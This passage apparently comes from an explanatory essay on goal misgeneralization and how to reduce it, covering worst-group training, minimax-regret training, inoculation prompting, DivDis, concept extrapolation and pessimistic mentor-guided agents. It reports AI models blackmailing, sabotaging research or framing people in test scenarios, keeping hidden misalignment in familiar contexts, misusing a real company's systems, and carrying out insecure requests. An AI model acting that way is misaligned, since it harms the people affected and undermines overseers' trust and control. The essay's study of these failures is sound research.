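Small differences in data and scoring make these comparisons harder. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but that response length explained most of this result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs every harmful dataset with a harmless one, so researchers can test competing explanations under the same conditions.

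## Ways to reduce ambiguity or act safely under it

When researchers mixed harmless conversations into the insecure-code data, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. Repaired models often do well on the test but keep the old behaviour on other inputs. Developers can add data or change the training objective so that fewer rules fit what the model is trained on. They can also try to make the model prefer the intended rule among those that remain. Or they can build a system that keeps track of several possible rules, and asks a person or acts cautiously when the rules disagree.

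### Adding the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to train on correctly labelled inputs for which the intended rule and the proxy give different answers. A few such inputs are often not enough, because in the two-cue model rare exceptions take effect only late in training, and a large network may memorise them.

Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, gives such examples more weight. If L_g(w) is the average loss on group g for a model with weights w, the procedure minimises

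max_g L_g(w)

instead of the average over all examples. The 56 water birds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so they contribute little to the average, but they determine the maximum for as long as they are the worst group.

Worst-group training takes the maximum loss only over groups that have at least one example. If every water bird in the data is on water and every land bird is on land, a model can classify both groups perfectly from the background, and the objective does not favour using the bird instead. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested this case by removing the exceptions from Waterbirds and two other datasets. Worst-group training did badly, in some settings no better than ordinary training or random guessing. JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, also did badly, because the first model makes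 hardly any mistakes when the proxy has no exceptions.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A team that trains agents in a simulator can generate counterexamples automatically, but it has to decide which ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes choosing the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is the agent's *regret*. For a policy π in level θ,

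G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and a perfect mouse averages 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could produce either mouse. But the mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in every level where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that selects levels for high regret will keep choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

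The paper proves a general version of both parts of this example. Suppose training finds an agent within ε of the optimum. If levels that separate the true goal from the proxy are rarer than ε, ordinary training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy. The alternative is to minimise regret on the worst possible choice of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent would have no regret on any level. An agent within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level, however rare, and is within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture of levels the simulator can produce.

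The experiments used three small maze games and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner game and in a version of keys and chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to stop this. The regret-based methods store and replay high-regret levels, and all of them succeeded at 1% in the corner game. ACCEL, the strongest, also trains on edited copies of the stored levels. With exact regrets, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

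Exact regrets could be computed only because a graph algorithm could solve each maze. The practical version uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in a level as its estimate of the best possible reward there. This failed in the keys and chests environment. An agent rarely collects a high reward by luck in a level with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to offer nothing to learn. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

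The adversary also can't select a level that never arises. When the training mixture had no separating levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Whoever writes the simulator therefore still has to allow for the relevant change. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels. According to the paper, this may fail in practice, since designers are most likely to have specified the reward badly for unusual cases.

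### Explaining the bad behaviour in the prompt

Training data for language models often mixes unwanted behaviour with behaviour that developers want the model to learn. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, if the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developers want only the capitals, they put "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt. Because the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish by default. The stated educational purpose in the insecure-code control experiment worked in much the same way.

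But with the instruction added, the data also fits a new rule, "behave like this when the prompt looks like the training prompts". Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues' finding that models do learn such rules. Inoculation prompting and later fine-tuning on harmless data each hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training context.

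Other researchers repeated seven inoculation experiments and found that some of the apparent benefit may not come from what the instruction says. In several experiments, training with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also reduced the unwanted behaviour. Even training with one standard system prompt and testing with another reduced emergent misalignment. The models likely tied what they learned to the wording of the training prompt, so they showed less of it when the test used different wording.

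This can suppress good behaviour along with bad. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and playful, and the instruction asked for playfulness. When tested, the model showed less of both traits. When the researchers replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of paraphrases, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly. But in three experiments on emergent misalignment, paraphrasing removed most or all of the protection the instruction had given.

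These experiments used fairly weak models and one random seed per setting. Irrelevant sentences also did not always have this effect; in the Spanish experiment, they strengthened both traits. The researchers could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from the change of prompt. Still, tests of an inoculated model should include prompts that resemble the training prompts, because otherwise they can't show whether the model has lost the behaviour or still produces it in familiar contexts.

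### Teaching reasons along with actions

Developers can also train models on examples of good behaviour and try to choose examples that lead the models to behave well in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios in which a model could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

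Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved when acting as agents with tools. The team attributes this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which left open how the models should behave as agents. The team thinks they fell back on what they had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction, about how an AI system behaves in a dramatic story. In support of this, the team found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

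The first training set contained thousands of scenarios very similar to the test. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions and the amount of training text in tokens.

| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions (30 million) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
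| The same, more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the assistant resisting the temptation, but they helped only a little. The team got the better answers in the third row by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics and honesty as it wrote them, then removed that instruction before training. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation, because the model learns to behave well without a prompt that explains that behaviour. The team also found that training on good answers preceded by an instruction to be ruthless reduced misalignment further.

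In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. This is much less like the test, in which the model has to act. Claude wrote the scenarios and first answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the content of the answers and very little from the advice format.

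Separate automated audits gave a different ranking from the test. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misalignment in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training this close to a test can stop the bad behaviour the test detects without removing much of the underlying misalignment.

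We might expect that outcome, since "don't blackmail people in scenarios like this" fits the similar scenarios as well as "act ethically" does. Why training on advice changed the model's behaviour is less obvious, because "give good advice but act badly" fits the advice data perfectly. The model's inductive bias must have favoured the broader rule. Emergent misalignment shows the same tendency with harmful advice. If models infer a character from the assistant's answers, well-reasoned answers should improve that character.

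Kutasov and colleagues also varied a feature that had been nearly constant in earlier safety training. They added descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful requests, even though the tools were of no use for those requests, and made the system prompts more varied. As a result, behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

### How far does it carry over?

Before this fine-tuning, developers can train a model on documents that describe how it should behave. Anthropic's team used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. But even after this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do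 you think?", which suggests they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data fitted two sets of values, and the models could adopt either one depending on the earlier documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

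On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI systems and the copy trained on documents about bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The good documents led to less blackmail, which agrees with Anthropic's result, but the bad documents led to better behaviour on another test. In the agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, whether they described good or bad behaviour.

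Anthropic's documents included explanations of principles as well as stories, and its models received safety training afterwards. Either difference could explain why the two companies' results disagree. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and that they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic says it has used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 still treated a real company's systems as part of a security exercise. The evidence suggests that training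 on explained principles generalises further than training on examples that closely match the test, but how much further is still hard to predict.

### Asking which rule was meant

If developers can't predict which rule a model will learn, they can try to make the system identify the possible rules and ask which one they intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, and Jessica Taylor and colleagues included it in a 2016 research agenda. Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, illustrates it with the usual example, an old and possibly fictional story about a network trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise bright pictures.

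A person looking at the same pictures might ask whether the labels referred to tanks, sunshine or brightness. Standard methods for choosing useful questions may not produce this question, because they assume that the basic concept is right and select cases near its boundary. If the system has already learned to classify by brightness, it will show the user patches of medium brightness. The user will correctly answer that these are not tanks, and the system will then apply the label only to very bright pictures. None of these answers could reveal that brightness was the wrong concept.

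Arbital lists several ways to look for a second concept. The system could draw a narrower boundary around the positive examples, or generate new examples from its current concept and check whether they differ from the real ones. If a tank classifier had learned only to detect brightness, for example, it would generate random bright images without tanks, which would show that its concept had left something out. Another option is to retrain the system without letting it use the concept it has already found.

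In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano argued that finding the ambiguity may be easier than ensuring that a system is motivated to ask about it, since a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about two proposed classifications. The computer-using agents that noticed an insecure request and carried it out anyway offer some support for this view.

### Diversify and disambiguate

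Lee, Yao and Finn turned the idea of a second concept into a method called DivDis. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The network has one shared body and several *heads*, which are output layers that each make their own prediction.

In the first stage, training minimises

Σ_i L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_(i≠j) I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_balance(f_i).

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head f_i on the labelled data, so every head has to fit that data. The second penalises heads whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs depend on each other. The third stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled inputs the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

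The dependence I is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions, the KL divergence

I(f_i, f_j) = KL(p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i)p(ŷ_j)).

Mutual information compares how often each pair of answers ŷ_i and ŷ_j occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads were independent. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds in all combinations equally often. If both heads rely on the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one relies on the bird and the other on the background, all four pairs of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could give the opposite of the other's answer while relying on the same cue. Penalising mutual information discourages that too, since each head's answer would still be predictable from the other's.

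In the second stage, a person labels the few unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets most of them right. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, they would disagree on a duck in a meadow, so the person would label that image. People can also choose a head without new labels by inspecting maps of the image regions each head uses.

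On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using the same kind of labels to choose its better member raised this to 36.0%. The improvement therefore came from making the heads differ. In the tests without exceptions, DivDis with four labelled examples from the new setting did better than retraining the last layer with 128 examples. On the cancer images in Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% at a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

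The results on the original datasets, which do contain exceptions, are more mixed. Many methods for handling misleading cues have settings that researchers choose by checking worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. With settings chosen this way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% for JTT and 85.6% for DivDis. With settings chosen by average accuracy, it fell to 62.5% for JTT but only to 81.0% for DivDis. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% either way, while JTT reached 81.1% with group labels for choosing settings and 40.6% without them.

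DivDis depends on unlabelled data with enough examples where the cues predict different labels. If only 5% of the new pictures show a bird on the wrong background, a head that uses the bird and one that uses the background still have a mutual information of about 0.71 bits, so the objective strongly penalises the pair of rules the designers hope to find. If the cues always match in the new pictures too, predictions on them can't reveal whether the heads use different cues.

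### When the concept itself breaks apart

Stuart Armstrong describes a broader version of this approach in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. *Model splintering* happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting together as they did before. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal to the new situation. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity but remained clearly continuous with the old one. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

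Armstrong's main example is an AI system that learns from videos of happy people. The data fit both the goal "make people happy" and the goal "make videos of happy people", and a powerful system with the second goal might fill the world with videos. Armstrong wants the system to generate both goals as candidates. People can then say which one they meant, or the system can pursue a cautious mixture of the two.

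One such mixture is log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ measures real happiness and R₂ counts videos. Suppose each unit of happiness or video has a fixed price and the system has a fixed budget. If the system maximised R₁ + R₂, it would spend everything on whichever is cheaper, almost certainly the videos. If it maximised the sum of the logarithms, it would spend half the budget on each, whatever the prices. This score falls without limit as either quantity approaches zero, so people would get some happiness, but half the budget would go on videos nobody needs. With ten candidate goals that each need separate spending in this way, the right one would get a tenth of the budget.

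Armstrong's team began with image classifiers. In one benchmark, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and other faces have the word "sad", and the system has to produce separate classifiers for expression and text. A simpler case places one handwritten digit above another, and the two digits always match in training. People see two features, but every curve of each digit is also a feature that predicts the label. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled data. The useful division is between top and bottom if those images combine a 0 above with a 1 below, but between left and right if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another.

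Armstrong believes, though he says he has not proved it, that a system with a good model of the world would find "make people happy" fairly easily. The rule about videos fits the training data better, but actual happy people still explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He also argues that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or fail, because human values are not a single well-defined target, so researchers have to find out by experiment. A classifier can show people the pictures on which its candidates disagree, but it is much less clear what to show them when two abstract concepts conflict inside an advanced system.

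### Agents that expect the worst

An agent can act cautiously even if it can't explain what it is uncertain about. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that judges each plan by the lowest reward predicted by any world model it still considers plausible, and sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0.9 for a new plan and another predicts 0.5, while both predict 0.6 for a familiar one. An agent that averages the predictions would choose the new plan, with an expected reward of 0.7, but the pessimistic agent would choose the familiar plan because the new one might yield only 0.5.

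*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with stronger guarantees. The agent predicts its future using all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones, as in Solomonoff induction. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could lose it far more than it could gain. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.

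If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L for ever, its expected future reward is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

The guarantee comes from the same kind of rule as "saferous". Let E be an event that has never happened. One possible program copies the real world until E first occurs and then gives −L for ever. It predicts everything the agent has experienced as well as the true program does, so no amount of experience counts against it. Its prior weight is roughly 2^(−K(E)) times that of the true program, where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

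L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause E. Only a mentor can do so. Nobody has to name E in advance, and the mentors need only know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. If E happens several times without harm, the agent's fear of it declines, and its own policy may eventually cause E too.

The agent also learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. It learns this by letting mentors act at random times, which become rarer, though only slowly under the theorem's schedule. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice that makes each reward count 1% less than the one before, mentors would still act about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

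Greater safety requires more help. L has to be about a million if K(E) + C is 20 bits, and about a trillion if it is 40 bits. The proven upper limit on the expected number of steps that the agent hands over for safety reasons grows in proportion to L. That limit is about seven billion steps if L is a million, the discount factor is the same and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe. The actual number could be much smaller.

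Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other problems. No computer can run the agent exactly, and nobody has tested an approximation on real tasks. The agent avoids new events whether they are good or bad, so it can't reach a superhuman result that is simple to describe and beyond all its mentors. The mentors must never cause the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

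### What people still have to supply

These methods differ in how much people must know beforehand. Worst-group training requires someone to suspect that the model might rely on the background, and to label it. DivDis requires only pictures from the new setting, and nobody has to identify the cue. But the conditions that matter for a rule like "saferous" don't exist yet, so nobody can collect pictures of them. The pessimistic agent can protect against dangers that nobody has thought of, but only by treating every simple novelty as a possible danger.

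Asking people is efficient only if the system starts with a short list that contains the right rule. If each answer halves the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to pick one from a list of 1,000. Without a list, 50 unlabelled pictures with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2⁵⁰ ways, and it takes 50 answers to settle them. The short list therefore has to come from inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues proved that a learner can't acquire that bias from earlier tasks alone. A method that trains two heads will miss the intended rule if two simpler proxies also fit the training data.

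Adding candidates makes it more likely that the list includes the intended rule, but also that the system will stop and ask. Suppose each proxy disagrees with the intended rule on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. With one proxy, the system asks about 5% of inputs. With ten it asks about at least 40%, and with 50 about at least 92%. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent such frequent questions, and Anthropic penalised unnecessary questions when it trained Mythos 5.

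The person who answers also has to know the right answer. If a system asks an engineer about some code and the engineer overlooks a bug in it, the reply will eliminate the honest rule and keep the evaluation simulator.
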